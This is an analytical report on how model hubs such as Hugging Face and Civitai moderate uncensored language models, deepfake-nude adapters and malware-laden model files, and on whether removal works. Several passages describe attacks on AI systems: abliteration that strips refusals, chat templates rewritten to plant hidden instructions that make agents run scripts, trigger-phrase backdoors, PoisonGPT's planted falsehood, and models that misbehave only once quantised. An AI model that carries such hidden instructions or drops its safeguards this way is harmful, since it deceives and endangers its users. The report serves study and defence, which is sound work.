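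GitHub is stricter about sexual abuse. In 2019 it disabled copies of an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, although Gorwa and Veale still found several copies there in autumn 2023. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* policy now covers AI tools designed to make NCII or certain other abusive or extremist material. Reviewers look at how a project is configured and marketed, its documentation, the sites it links to and the kind of help its maintainers give users.

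The difference in treatment is defensible because companies hire people to break into their systems and find weaknesses, and those people need working attack tools. It is hard to think of a comparable group that needs to make fake nude images of strangers.

Civitai started in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Its staff told users that they had copied its terms from a standard hosting agreement and that "none of us are lawyers". In mid-2023, facing complaints from users, it banned sexual violence, child abuse imagery and hate. It also banned suggestive pictures of real people and required their clothing to meet a "conservative high school dress code".

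A moderator was supposed to review new images made with any model marked as showing a real person or a minor. But the uploader chose whether to mark the model, and someone making illegal images had good reason not to. Civitai was also reluctant to ban offenders rather than just delete what they had made. In April 2024 it launched Vault, a paid storage feature, and advertised that customers would keep access to their favourite models even if the site deleted them.

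A host can enforce a rule about clothing on images that people make or post on its site, but not on a model that someone downloads, because the same adapter can generate a woman in a coat or naked. In 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, so its moderators at least don't have to guess what each uploader intended.

### A model that can do harm and a model designed for it

Hugging Face's rule on hacking depends on a model's intended purpose, since many ordinary coding models can write malicious code. Staff therefore need evidence of the uploader's intent, and the easiest evidence to find is the model's name.

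In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a model whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing its weights. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same uploader still had other unrestricted models on the hub. One was a gated, uncensored version of the same base model, which the uploader claimed refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

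Other people's models also stayed up, including several that their makers openly marketed for attacks. One uploader said they had tested a model by having it write working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. That seems at least as clear a breach as the name of the model that Hugging Face removed. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had treated the models differently.

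The gate might explain why the uploader's other version wasn't removed, though a gate doesn't change what a model was designed for. It can't explain the rest. Someone may have complained about one model and not the others, but that is a guess.

Relying on names also makes enforcement easy to evade. For example, three uploads might be built on the same coding model. The first has no refusals and is named "uncensored". The second is an identical file with "for cyberattacks" in its name. The maker of the third trained it further on stolen malware and gave it a dull name and an empty model card. A moderator who goes by labels would remove only the second, and its uploader could rename it and try again. Only the third was designed for attacks, and finding it would require testing the model or examining its training data.

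Labels still matter a little, because inexperienced criminals can more easily find a model that is labelled for attacks. GitHub looks at documentation, links and user support as well as the name. This seems better than relying on the name alone, although it takes more time and an uploader can omit the other three.

### The dispute over unrestricted models

Critics worry most about powerful models. The AI company Anthropic found in September 2026 that the base model behind the October case wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests of its willingness to cause harm, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone.

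Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between doing that and offering the result to everyone. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called the models "certainly problematic". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks their benefits don't justify the risks.

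Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, replies that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He says most demand comes from legitimate research. Download counts can't confirm this, but Woodward agrees that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate weaknesses.

SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that commercial models blocked Hugging Face's own requests when it was analysing the July 2026 intrusion, so it used a model with open weights instead. This is a good argument for giving defenders models that will examine malicious code, but a weaker one for giving them uncensored models, because the model Hugging Face used was apparently an ordinary release.

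Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He favours looking for ways to customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards. A security company could then have a model that analyses ransomware but still refuses to help with, say, building a bomb. That would meet much of the legitimate demand, though it wouldn't stop anyone from uploading a fully uncensored version.

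In 2023, Hugging Face took the general position that an "all-or-nothing" view of openness ignores context and that it should examine potential harm case by case. This is reasonable in principle, but case-by-case judgement can look arbitrary when a company doesn't explain its decisions. The October removal looks arbitrary for this reason.

### How much enforcement there is

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", about 0.2% of its 3 million models. The count excludes similar models whose uploaders didn't tag them this way. The tagged models don't necessarily break the rules, because the policy doesn't ban removing refusals as such.

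Models that generate sexual images of real people are better evidence of weak enforcement, because the rule on them is clearer. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the hub made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities. Their filenames were explicit, so moderators could have recognized their purpose easily. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found evidence of moderation in just 3% of the Spaces it audited.

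A shortage of staff may be part of the reason. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023, when it already hosted tens of thousands of models. The size of Hugging Face's moderation team is apparently not public. If 1% of its models drew one complaint a year and each complaint took half an hour to settle, the work would take 15,000 hours a year, enough to occupy roughly eight or nine full-time moderators. Hugging Face, worth $12.9 billion, could afford to employ them, but searching for harmful models that nobody reports would require many more moderators.

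Hugging Face publishes takedown requests "for accountability and transparency", according to its *HF Legal* page. There were 10 by November 2023, and its *Takedown notices* lists five more up to July 2024. Most came from rights holders, such as the Pokémon Company and *The New York Times*. The requests provide little information about hate speech, malware or sexual images, because staff can remove these under the content policy without a formal legal notice.

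### What outsiders can't find out

One of those published notices shows why disclosure is useful. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing whatever they liked. Staff cited the underlying software's licence, which bans political and religious activities. Hugging Face first published the removal request with parts blacked out. After journalists covered a draft of Gorwa and Veale's article, the company revealed more and said the rights holder had sent the request.

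Gorwa and Veale couldn't establish whether there had been official pressure. But they could see which rule Hugging Face had applied and object that it let a software developer's eccentric licence determine whether people may mock a head of state. They could also compare the decision with GitHub's response to similar requests from China in 2021, when GitHub apparently declined to remove the material worldwide.

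Nobody can examine the October 2026 decision in this way. Outsiders don't know whether staff tested the model or only read its name, or whether they looked at the similar models and decided to keep them. If they did look, Hugging Face's rule is more permissive than its policy suggests, and critics would want a stricter policy. If they didn't, Hugging Face rarely applies its rule, and critics would want more moderators.

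Counting the models still online is little help in working out how many Hugging Face has removed. A visitor who found 6,500 uncensored models could not tell whether it had removed 5,000 others that year or only one. Reduced visibility is even harder to detect, because the model's page looks the same. Gorwa and Veale point out that outsiders can't judge how much Hugging Face relies on this measure unless it discloses when it uses it.

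The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish moderation data at least once a year. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Yearly totals can show how often a host removes content, but not why it removed one model and kept another.

Hugging Face could publish a statement of reasons for each model it disables. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a short record of the restriction, the grounds for it and the facts behind the decision. Hugging Face could leave out the model's name and the uploader's personal details to avoid advertising copies of the model. Uploaders could then learn from past decisions, and researchers could check whether staff treat similar models alike.

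## Automated checks for harmful behaviour

Most of Hugging Face's moderation begins with a report, so a harmful model that nobody complains about can stay up indefinitely. A program could search for such models. Hugging Face already runs programs that search uploads for malicious code, unsafe file formats and leaked passwords. Its security documentation lists nothing comparable for models that write hate speech or make sexual images of real people.

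### Scanning files for malicious code

Opening a model file can run a hidden program. The main risk comes from pickle, the default format for saving models in PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building them. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, and an attacker can add an instruction that runs a command on the user's computer. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) compared eight formats for saving models and rated only safetensors, which stores weights but no code, as safe.

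According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub lists the outside functions that each pickle file imports, so visitors can spot suspicious ones before they download the file. The company also scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. If a file looks unsafe, visitors see a warning and the owner is advised to remove it. This advice helps only if the owner didn't plant the malware.

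Security companies supply much of the scanning. Cisco says its scanner checks common model formats "in milliseconds, not minutes". Since October 2025 the hub has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware. *4M Models Scanned* reports that Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by April 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports that these scans found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, a category broad enough to include many files that never harmed anyone.

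Some malware still gets through. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and had reached Hugging Face's trending list. The page showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), though the attackers may well have inflated that number. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) says the hub's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, which would leave out many quantised chat models.

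### What it would cost to run every model

A file scanner never has to run the model. To find out what a model says or draws, someone has to load it, send it requests and judge the results. Lin and colleagues, who searched Hugging Face for uncensored language models, estimated that installing a model takes at least 10 minutes. The time adds up quickly:

| Models | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
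|---|---|---|
| 700,000 (their figure for June 2024) | About 13 years | About 5 days |
| 3 million (December 2026) | About 57 years | About 3 weeks |

Running a thousand machines for three weeks would be expensive but possible. At $2 per machine-hour, which is only a guess, the 500,000 hours would cost $1 million. Keeping up with new uploads would cost much less. The hub has gained about 2.7 million models since August 2023, or about 2,200 a day, which 16 machines running around the clock could install.

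Ten minutes is a minimum, though, and doesn't include the testing itself. The largest models need several expensive chips, and the tester has to pair each adapter with the right base model. People also change models after uploading them, so a host would have to repeat the tests.

Hubs test so little partly because of money, but deciding what should count as failing is a harder problem. Hardly anyone has a legitimate use for a model file that secretly installs spyware, whereas a model that generates slurs can help someone build a filter. Some tests would also be illegal to run, because a tester who checks whether an image model can produce sexual images of children may end up producing them. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes inspecting a model's internal workings for signs of such training material without generating any images, but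 leaves the experiments to future work.

### Judging a model by its name and relatives

Reading what the uploader wrote about a model, as in the tag count that Stokel-Walker reported, takes much less effort than testing the model's behaviour, but it only works when the uploader is candid.

Lin and colleagues built a program, UFinder, that also considers what a model came from. One model in their study had a card that said nothing about safeguards, but its metadata (the structured details attached to the page) listed a training dataset known to contain harmful content. UFinder turns this kind of clue into a prediction:

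1. The researchers gathered 17,104 language models and 1,309 datasets. They linked each one to whatever its maker had built it from, whether by fine-tuning, merging, compressing, copying or removing refusals.
2. UFinder converts each item's description and listed origins into a long list of numbers, h.
3. It then updates each item v using its neighbours u in the network: h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤWhᵤ. W is a table of numbers learned in training, and αᵥᵤ sets how much each neighbour counts.
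4. A final step converts the result into a probability that the model is uncensored. The researchers trained the system on 2,436 models that they had already labelled, half of them uncensored.

So if a model with an uninformative card descends from an uncensored model and a toxic dataset, UFinder will probably flag it. The researchers repeatedly trained UFinder on four-fifths of the labelled examples and tested it on the rest. They compared it with simpler methods:

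| Method | Labelled models classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Searching names and descriptions for telltale words | 74.2% |
| Asking a language model to read the descriptions | 85.4% |
| Passing labels directly from relative to relative | 87.0% |
| UFinder | 98.9% |

The labelled examples were probably easier to classify than the hub's models as a whole. The uncensored ones came from a directory of such models or carried an "uncensored" tag, while the others came from companies and non-profits that described their safety training. A program could do well on this test partly by distinguishing hobbyists' models from companies' models, which wouldn't help it classify the many ordinary models that hobbyists upload.

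One of UFinder's mistakes was to label a small Llama model from Meta as uncensored because its model card warned about risky output. Meta had in fact given the model safety training. A host that acted on such predictions would penalise uploaders for honest warnings.

UFinder flagged 11,598 models. To check its predictions, the researchers sent 55 harmful requests, five from each of 11 categories, to 84 uncensored models and 22 censored ones. They counted an answer as compliance if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases.

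| Type of request | Uncensored models complied | Censored models complied |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 89.1% | 30.0% |
| Hate, insults and violence | 53.3% | 19.3% |
| Adult content | 39.8% | 15.0% |
| All 11 categories | 69.3% | 23.1% |

This count is crude, since a model that changes the subject or writes nonsense also counts as complying. But two AI judges rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the averages were above 4 for the uncensored models and below 2 for the others, so the difference between the groups looks real. A host would still have to choose a cut-off, because ordinary models answered almost a quarter of the requests.

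Lin and colleagues concluded that all 84 of the flagged models they checked were uncensored. Even if those 84 were a simple random sample, up to about 3.5% of the 11,598 flagged models, or some 400, could still be wrongly flagged. Their definition of uncensored also includes models that never had any safety training, such as GPT-J, so a flagged model wasn't necessarily built to do harm.

UFinder has not checked every model on the hub. The researchers found 15,732 of their 17,104 candidates by searching for words such as "uncensored", so the program mostly sorted models that uploaders had already labelled in such terms. A harmful model with an innocuous name and an empty card would probably never become a candidate, and UFinder would have little information to judge it by if it did.

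### Reading a Space's code and testing the app

Spaces are easier to examine because many have public code and are already running. For its audit of popular Spaces, AI Forensics had a language model read the source code and look for any step that blocked harmful requests or pictures. This method is fast, but it can miss a filter applied by an outside service that a Space uses, and it can count a filter that appears in the code but may not work.

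Sending a model a request gives more direct evidence. In the same audit, AI Forensics asked nine image-editing models to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph, and seven complied. A researcher judged those results by eye, which would take too long for thousands of Spaces.

In August 2026 AI Forensics announced a prototype that automates the test. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) explains that checking for nudity alone isn't enough, because an app may be drawing an invented person or someone who consented. The method therefore checks whether the face in the edited picture matches the one in the original photograph, and whether the picture has become sexual. If both are true, the app can probably make NCII. Free software exists for both checks.

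Bouchaud and Faddoul argue that many Spaces can be tested automatically, despite the objection that each one runs its own code. They report that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a toolkit that lets other programs send requests to an app. This answers the objection for most Spaces, though they concede that it doesn't cover all of them.

The prototype found "multiple" Spaces that could undress people. Bouchaud and Faddoul give no total or error rates, so the result shows that automatic testing is possible but not how well it works. They acknowledge that the cut-off for a matching face is arbitrary and that ordinary nudity detectors miss some abuse, such as sexual poses of clothed women.

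Their method also needs a starting photograph. An adapter trained on one woman's face can generate images of her from a text prompt alone, so the program would have nothing to compare the result with. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding a program that recognises celebrities, but that wouldn't protect a woman who isn't famous. To protect her, a host would need a reference photograph, perhaps one she supplied with a complaint.

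Unintended bias needs a different kind of test because a single request isn't enough to detect it. To check a comment filter for bias, a host would need hundreds of harmless comments from each group of speakers, with correct labels, in every language the filter covers. Image generators and programs that sort job applications would each need their own tests. Uploaders are better placed than the host to run these tests because they know what their models are for.

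### Why most alarms could be false

High accuracy can be misleading when harmful models are rare. The *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1*, for a small filter that checks requests to image-editing apps, reports about 99% accuracy on 971 test requests. Only 70 of those were risky, so a filter that approved everything would have scored 93%. The card's F1 score, which combines the share of risky requests caught with the share of alarms that were right, is lower, at about 0.92.

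Harmful models are probably much rarer on the hub than risky requests were in that test. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that 0.5% of 3 million models are harmful, and that a test catches 95% of the harmful models (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the others (its specificity).

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14,250 | 29,850 | 44,100 |
| Passed | 750 | 2,955,150 | 2,955,900 |
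| All models | 15,000 | 2,985,000 | 3,000,000 |

Of the 44,100 flagged models, 14,250 (about 32%) are harmful. If the host removed all of them, it would take down about two harmless models for every harmful one. If only 0.1% of all models were harmful, about 9% of flagged models would be harmful.

A host using such a test would therefore need people to check the flags. At half an hour each, 44,100 reviews would take about 22,000 hours, or a year's work for 12 or 13 moderators. That seems affordable for Hugging Face, and much more manageable than reviewing 3 million models by hand. Reviewers could start with Spaces that are currently running, which the host can switch off.

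A second test could reduce the work. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, running it on the 44,100 flagged models would leave about 13,800, of which 98% would be harmful. But tests that use similar prompts are unlikely to make independent mistakes. For example, both tests might wrongly flag a medical model because it discusses poisons.

### Triggers and planted falsehoods

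The arithmetic above also holds only if a harmful model behaves badly during the test. Mithril Security's 2023 demonstration model, PoisonGPT, would pass almost any general test. The company planted the model's false claim about the first man on the moon using a published editing technique that changes a single layer. It adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to the layer's weights, an even smaller change than a typical adapter makes.

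Mithril then ran the original and the edited model on ToxiGen, a test about hateful text, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The test had little chance of finding the edit because it doesn't cover astronauts. If a planted falsehood affects one question in a million, a tester who asks 10,000 random questions has about a 1% chance of finding it.

A trigger phrase can be even harder to find, because the tester has to guess it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word phrases.

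An attacker can add harmful behaviour to a model without changing its weights. Many chat models come with a chat template, a small program that turns the user's conversation into the text the model reads. An attacker can rewrite this template to add instructions that the user never sees. According to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), Fogel and colleagues tested such templates in 2026 on 18 models and four programs for running them. Some of the hidden instructions took effect only when a trigger phrase appeared. A tester who loads the weights with a standard template would not detect the attack.

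Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantised, so a host would have to test the quantised versions too. Comparing an upload with its base model can reveal that someone changed the weights, but this does little to identify harmful models because every fine-tuned variant has changed weights.

Checking who uploaded a model may be more useful than testing its responses. PoisonGPT and the fake OpenAI release both relied on looking like the work of a trusted publisher. A host could easily hold back any new account whose name is one letter away from a well-known one. This check wouldn't stop an attacker who builds a reputation under an original name.

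### The November 2026 malware scan

Düzgün, who writes for the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan checked for malicious chat templates and for data hidden after the weights in GGUF files, the usual format for quantised models. It found five malicious repositories from two accounts, and all five offered uncensored models.

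Two of them had a Windows program for spying on the user and stealing passwords added after the weights. The programs that run GGUF models ignore anything after the weights, so the models worked normally. The chat template contained an instruction to begin each answer with a command that would unpack and start the malware if the user ran it. The templates in the other three were written to make AI agents download and run a script. Loading any of the five was harmless in itself.

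This scan read 572,184 chat templates as text, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). It could cover the whole hub because it didn't run any models. A hidden program is better evidence than a suspicious answer from a model, because anyone can extract the program from the file and examine it. The specialised scan also caught files that antivirus programs and pickle scanners had not flagged.

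The attacker uploaded the two spying models with clean templates and changed the templates only on the day of the scan. A check at upload would have found the hidden program if it searched the right place, but not the instructions for starting it. This is a good reason to scan again after every change, as Hugging Face says it does.

Five in 3.27 million is a minimum. Düzgün describes four places where an attacker can hide data in a GGUF file. Only two have been seen in real attacks, and someone may find a fifth. The scan was also not designed to assess models' output, so a model that generates racist abuse on request would pass if nobody had tampered with its file.

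The headline of Düzgün's report gives a figure of over 2,400 victims, but this is based on 2,428 downloads. Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and KIberblick adds that nobody knows how many computers were infected. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. That day, KIberblick found an identical copy of one of the malicious files still available on Ollama, with 173 downloads.

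## Copying, and what removal achieves

The copy on Ollama outlasted the ones on Hugging Face because a host can disable only the repositories on its own site. Most copying is more routine. For example, one person downloads a model, another quantises it and uploads the smaller file under a different account, and a third lists that file on another hub. None of them needs the original uploader's help, and anyone can copy any of the copies.

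Lin and colleagues report that 8,647 (about 75%) of the 11,598 uncensored language models that UFinder flagged were compressed copies. A third of the 11,598 had also spread to a group of five other platforms. Compression restored few refusals in the researchers' tests, where a sample of compressed models answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 72% for the models they were compressed from.

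### 10a Labs' count of copies

The most detailed study of this copying is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest an uncensored model, including some in Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific makers. GPT-5 then sorted the resulting 17,727 repositories. Originals were models whose safety behaviour someone had deliberately changed, and compressed copies only repackaged those models.

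| GPT-5's label | Repositories, January 2024 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 |
| Compressed copy | 8,164 |
| Merge of several models | 547 |
| Malicious dataset | 178 |
| False match | 5,367 |

The 3,471 originals had 8,164 copies, an average of 2.4 each, but the copies were very unevenly spread. One maker's 192 originals accounted for roughly 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged about 1.9. 10a Labs does not report how many originals had no copies. That number is important because a model without copies disappears from the hub when the host removes it.

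No person checked GPT-5's labels, and 10a Labs did not measure how often they were wrong. The search would also have missed models with unremarkable names. The study counted copies only on Hugging Face, so it leaves out those on Ollama and other sites.

### Three accounts and half the copies

Deleting an original model does not remove its quantised copies, which usually belong to somebody else. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 makers of uncensored models and 1,011 copiers, and only 24% of the makers also made copies.

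Most makers (61%) had published a single model, while three accounts had produced 52% of all the copies. The largest account, with 2,905 copies, takes public requests and runs a partly automated process. The second had 936 and the third had 364. The student who runs the third account claims to belong to the same team as the largest, so that team may be responsible for 40% of all copies.

10a Labs concludes that action against a few copiers would affect the supply more than action against the same number of makers. That is plausible, but closing the three accounts would achieve less than one might expect from their 52% share of copies, because a popular model has copies elsewhere. Suppose Hugging Face also deleted the original, and each copy independently had a 52% chance of belonging to one of the three accounts. A model with two copies would then have a 27% chance of disappearing from the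 hub, and a model with five copies only a 4% chance.

Closing the accounts would also do some damage, because the student's account holds over 26,000 models and only a small share are uncensored. Other people could take over the work, since free tools automate quantisation and Hugging Face hosts a service for it. A more sensible step would be to ask the big copiers to stop copying anything Hugging Face has removed. Hugging Face would still have to decide which uncensored models break its rules.

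The second-largest copier's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs cites this as an example of how little removal achieves and says the 936 copies persist elsewhere, but it doesn't count how many are still available. Checking how many of the 936 models people can still get in compressed form would be a fairly direct test of the claim.

### Civitai's ban and the move to Hugging Face

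In 2025 Civitai removed a whole class of models at once, which created a rough natural experiment. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that in April, under pressure from payment companies, the site stopped people earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find. On 22 May Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. The ban even covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face.

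Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment firms. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law against non-consensual intimate imagery that President Trump had signed that week. Biometric Update reports that Civitai's payment processor suspended its service around the same time, and that old deepfake requests and the replies to them stayed on the site.

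Users had expected the ban and began organising an archive on Discord earlier in May. Some shared a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. By July, 404 Media had found over 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, under names such as "Test model". Searching the hub for a celebrity's name would not find them, but the archivists had built a separate website where a visitor could enter a model's old name or address and get a link to the new copy.

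A smaller policy change had already set off a similar rush. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied 23,947 image models on eight sites, including an archive that mostly links to files stored elsewhere. They counted a model as harmful if it advertised something that at least one of seven hubs prohibits or restricts, so this category includes models for copyrighted cartoon characters as well as models for sexual images of real people. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. Of the harmful models created that month and listed on the archive, 79% were added to it on 24 April.

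Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media. More than a week after that report, Transformer found the models still up and sent the company a list of links. Hugging Face removed some of the models, left others up, and didn't close the accounts of the few people who had uploaded most of the collection. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, asked people to report such content, but did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company was looking for it proactively.

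A year later, most of those uploaders still had accounts, though some or all of their models were gone, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Other users were hosting similar adapters. One had more than a dozen for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. The purpose was again clear from the filenames.

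The experiment tested what happens when one hub removes models and another largely leaves them up. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if both removed them.

### Is removal useless?

The best evidence that models remain available after leaving a hub comes from a study of a 4chan board where users ask each other for fake nudes. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) spent six weeks in early 2026 collecting links to 1,451 sexual models, and 98.7% of the links led to a single archive. Of the models on that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original hub at least once, yet people could still download them. Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should concentrate on preventing harmful models from being published.

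But they collected only links that still worked. Any models that removal had wiped out would be missing from the sample, so the 63% doesn't measure what share of deleted models survives. Measuring that requires starting from a list of deletions. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media found about a tenth as many on Hugging Face two months later. The true survival rate is probably higher than that, because the archivists were still uploading and other people shared files by torrent. Even so, a large majority of the deleted models may have become hard to find.

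Wang and colleagues report in *Monet* that hubs had mirrored 41% of the harmful image models from one another. That figure counts every harmful model on the archive as mirrored, since the archive exists to copy models. Without the archive, the share is 1,442 of 15,629 models, or about 9%.

There are signs that the ban made these models harder to get. 404 Media had predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that it would hinder people who wanted them "at least temporarily". In July 2025 another hub, Tensor.Art, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described the people who make such models as "running out of easy hosting options". That month a 4chan user complained that people had been making new adapters privately since the ban, and that those for two celebrities could not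 be found.

Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues quote that complaint in *It Takes a Forum* (2026), but they also found that 4chan users mentioned models, adapters and file-sharing services more often in July and August 2025. They suggest that some of the sharing had moved from Civitai to the forum. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so the data cannot show whether the forum was busier than before.

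How easily people can use a model seems to matter more than how many models exist. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored language models, and classed about a quarter of them as malicious. People started roughly 30 such projects a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth picked up in mid-2025, as Ollama's library matured, whereas uploads of new uncensored models surged only in November, when Weidmann released his tool for removing refusals. Ollama appears in 43% of the projects' instructions and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%.

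The timing is consistent with developers using whatever they can install with one command, but it doesn't prove that they do. Coding assistants were making every kind of software easier to write in 2025, and 10a Labs had no comparison group of ordinary projects. If developers do choose models this way, removing a model from Ollama's library could reduce its use even if 50 copies remained on Hugging Face. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) similarly holds distribution platforms mainly responsible for how accessible harmful image and video models are.

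Removal is therefore still useful. It does little to stop a determined person who knows where the archive is, but it takes away the search results, preview pictures and one-click installation that bring in everyone else. It probably achieves most when few people want the model. An adapter of a woman who isn't famous may have no copies if the host acts within a day, whereas archivists will save one of a film star. Removal achieves least for uncensored chat models, because replacements are easy to make. Makers published about 89 originals a month before Weidmann's tool came out and about 338 a month afterwards.

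### What would settle it

Hosts could measure the effect of removal by counting downloads of a model and all its known copies, on every hub, before and after they remove it. They would also need similar models that stayed up, since interest in any model fades:

remaining share = (after ÷ before, for removed models) ÷ (after ÷ before, for similar models left up)

Suppose downloads of removed models and their copies fall from 1,000 a month to 150, while downloads in the comparison group fall from 1,000 to 900. The remaining share is 0.15 ÷ 0.9, or about 17%, so removal has cut downloads by about 83% relative to the comparison group. If the share were close to 100%, removal would have had little effect on downloads, as the sceptics claim.

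Published download counts aren't good enough to measure what removal achieves. The average harmful model has about 23,000 downloads on the archive that Wang and colleagues studied and 1,500 on Civitai, but the archive's totals may include downloads from the sites it copied. Hugging Face and Ollama have better records. A host with a backlog of reports could also handle borderline cases in random order, which would give it a fair comparison group without leaving anything up longer than it otherwise would. Downloads are only a proxy for harm, because one person with one copy can make thousands of pictures.

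### Shared lists of removed files

Wang and colleagues want hubs to tell each other what they have removed and to track copies across sites. The simplest way is to share hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. With the common SHA-256 method, identical files always get the same hash and different files practically never do. A hub could check the hash of each new upload against the shared hashes and block any match before the file went public. This would also provide some of the prevention that Cui and colleagues want.

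Civitai already identified its models by SHA-256 codes. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich had a spreadsheet of the deleted models that included these codes, and 404 Media's reporter used it to find the copies on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have run the same check automatically. The archivists' website also lets users search by code, which gives the archivists a reason to leave the files unaltered.

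Blocking known files on Hugging Face would hurt the archive that Wang and colleagues studied, because Hugging Face is its main file store. The archive would be affected even if it ignored a shared list, which it might do, since it publishes no content policy. The researchers traced 3,820 of the archive's files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to 424 accounts. Two of the repositories appeared from the filenames to hold the same 9,982 files. About 80% of the repositories had no model card or an empty one, so users would have had little to report, but a hash check doesn't depend on the card.

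Exact matching is easy to defeat, however. Changing one character in a file's text label produces a completely different hash without affecting the model. Quantisation changes nearly every number, so the list would need a separate entry for each compressed version. Someone could also double every number in an adapter's table B and halve every number in its table A, which would change the hash but leave the product BA, and so every picture, the same.

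A host could catch that trick by comparing the adapters' products. If x and y list the numbers in two products in the same order, their similarity is (x · y) ÷ (|x||y|). The result is 1 for the disguised copy, slightly less for a quantised one and usually near 0 for an unrelated adapter. Copies of whole models are harder to detect, because an uncensored variant is almost identical to the harmless model it came from. The host would have to compare how each upload differs from that base model, and rounding errors from quantisation could hide the difference.

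Hubs also disagree about what to ban. Two of the models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might well want them for satire. Civitai's rule against models of real people covers them, but Hugging Face has no explicit rule of this kind. A shared list would therefore need to include the reason for each removal, so that each hub could apply its own policy. Uploaders would also need a quick way to appeal, since one hub's mistake could otherwise block them everywhere.

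## Evidence of misuse of image models

Adapters like those Civitai banned can put a real person's face into any picture. Many users run them on their own computers, which makes it hard to find out what people do with them. Most researchers have therefore counted what is visible on the hubs, such as models, downloads, posted images and paid requests. In June 2026 the research group AI Forensics began a more direct test, recording what people asked image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face to do.

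### Nearly 35,000 models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the largest count. It covers every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", 34,439 in total, with 14.9 million downloads between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. A first look suggested that nearly all were meant to produce lifelike pictures of real people. About 80% were LoRA adapters. Some uploaders said they had needed only 20 photographs, and one online tutorial claimed that an adapter could be trained in 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

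The uploaders used the word "celebrity" loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

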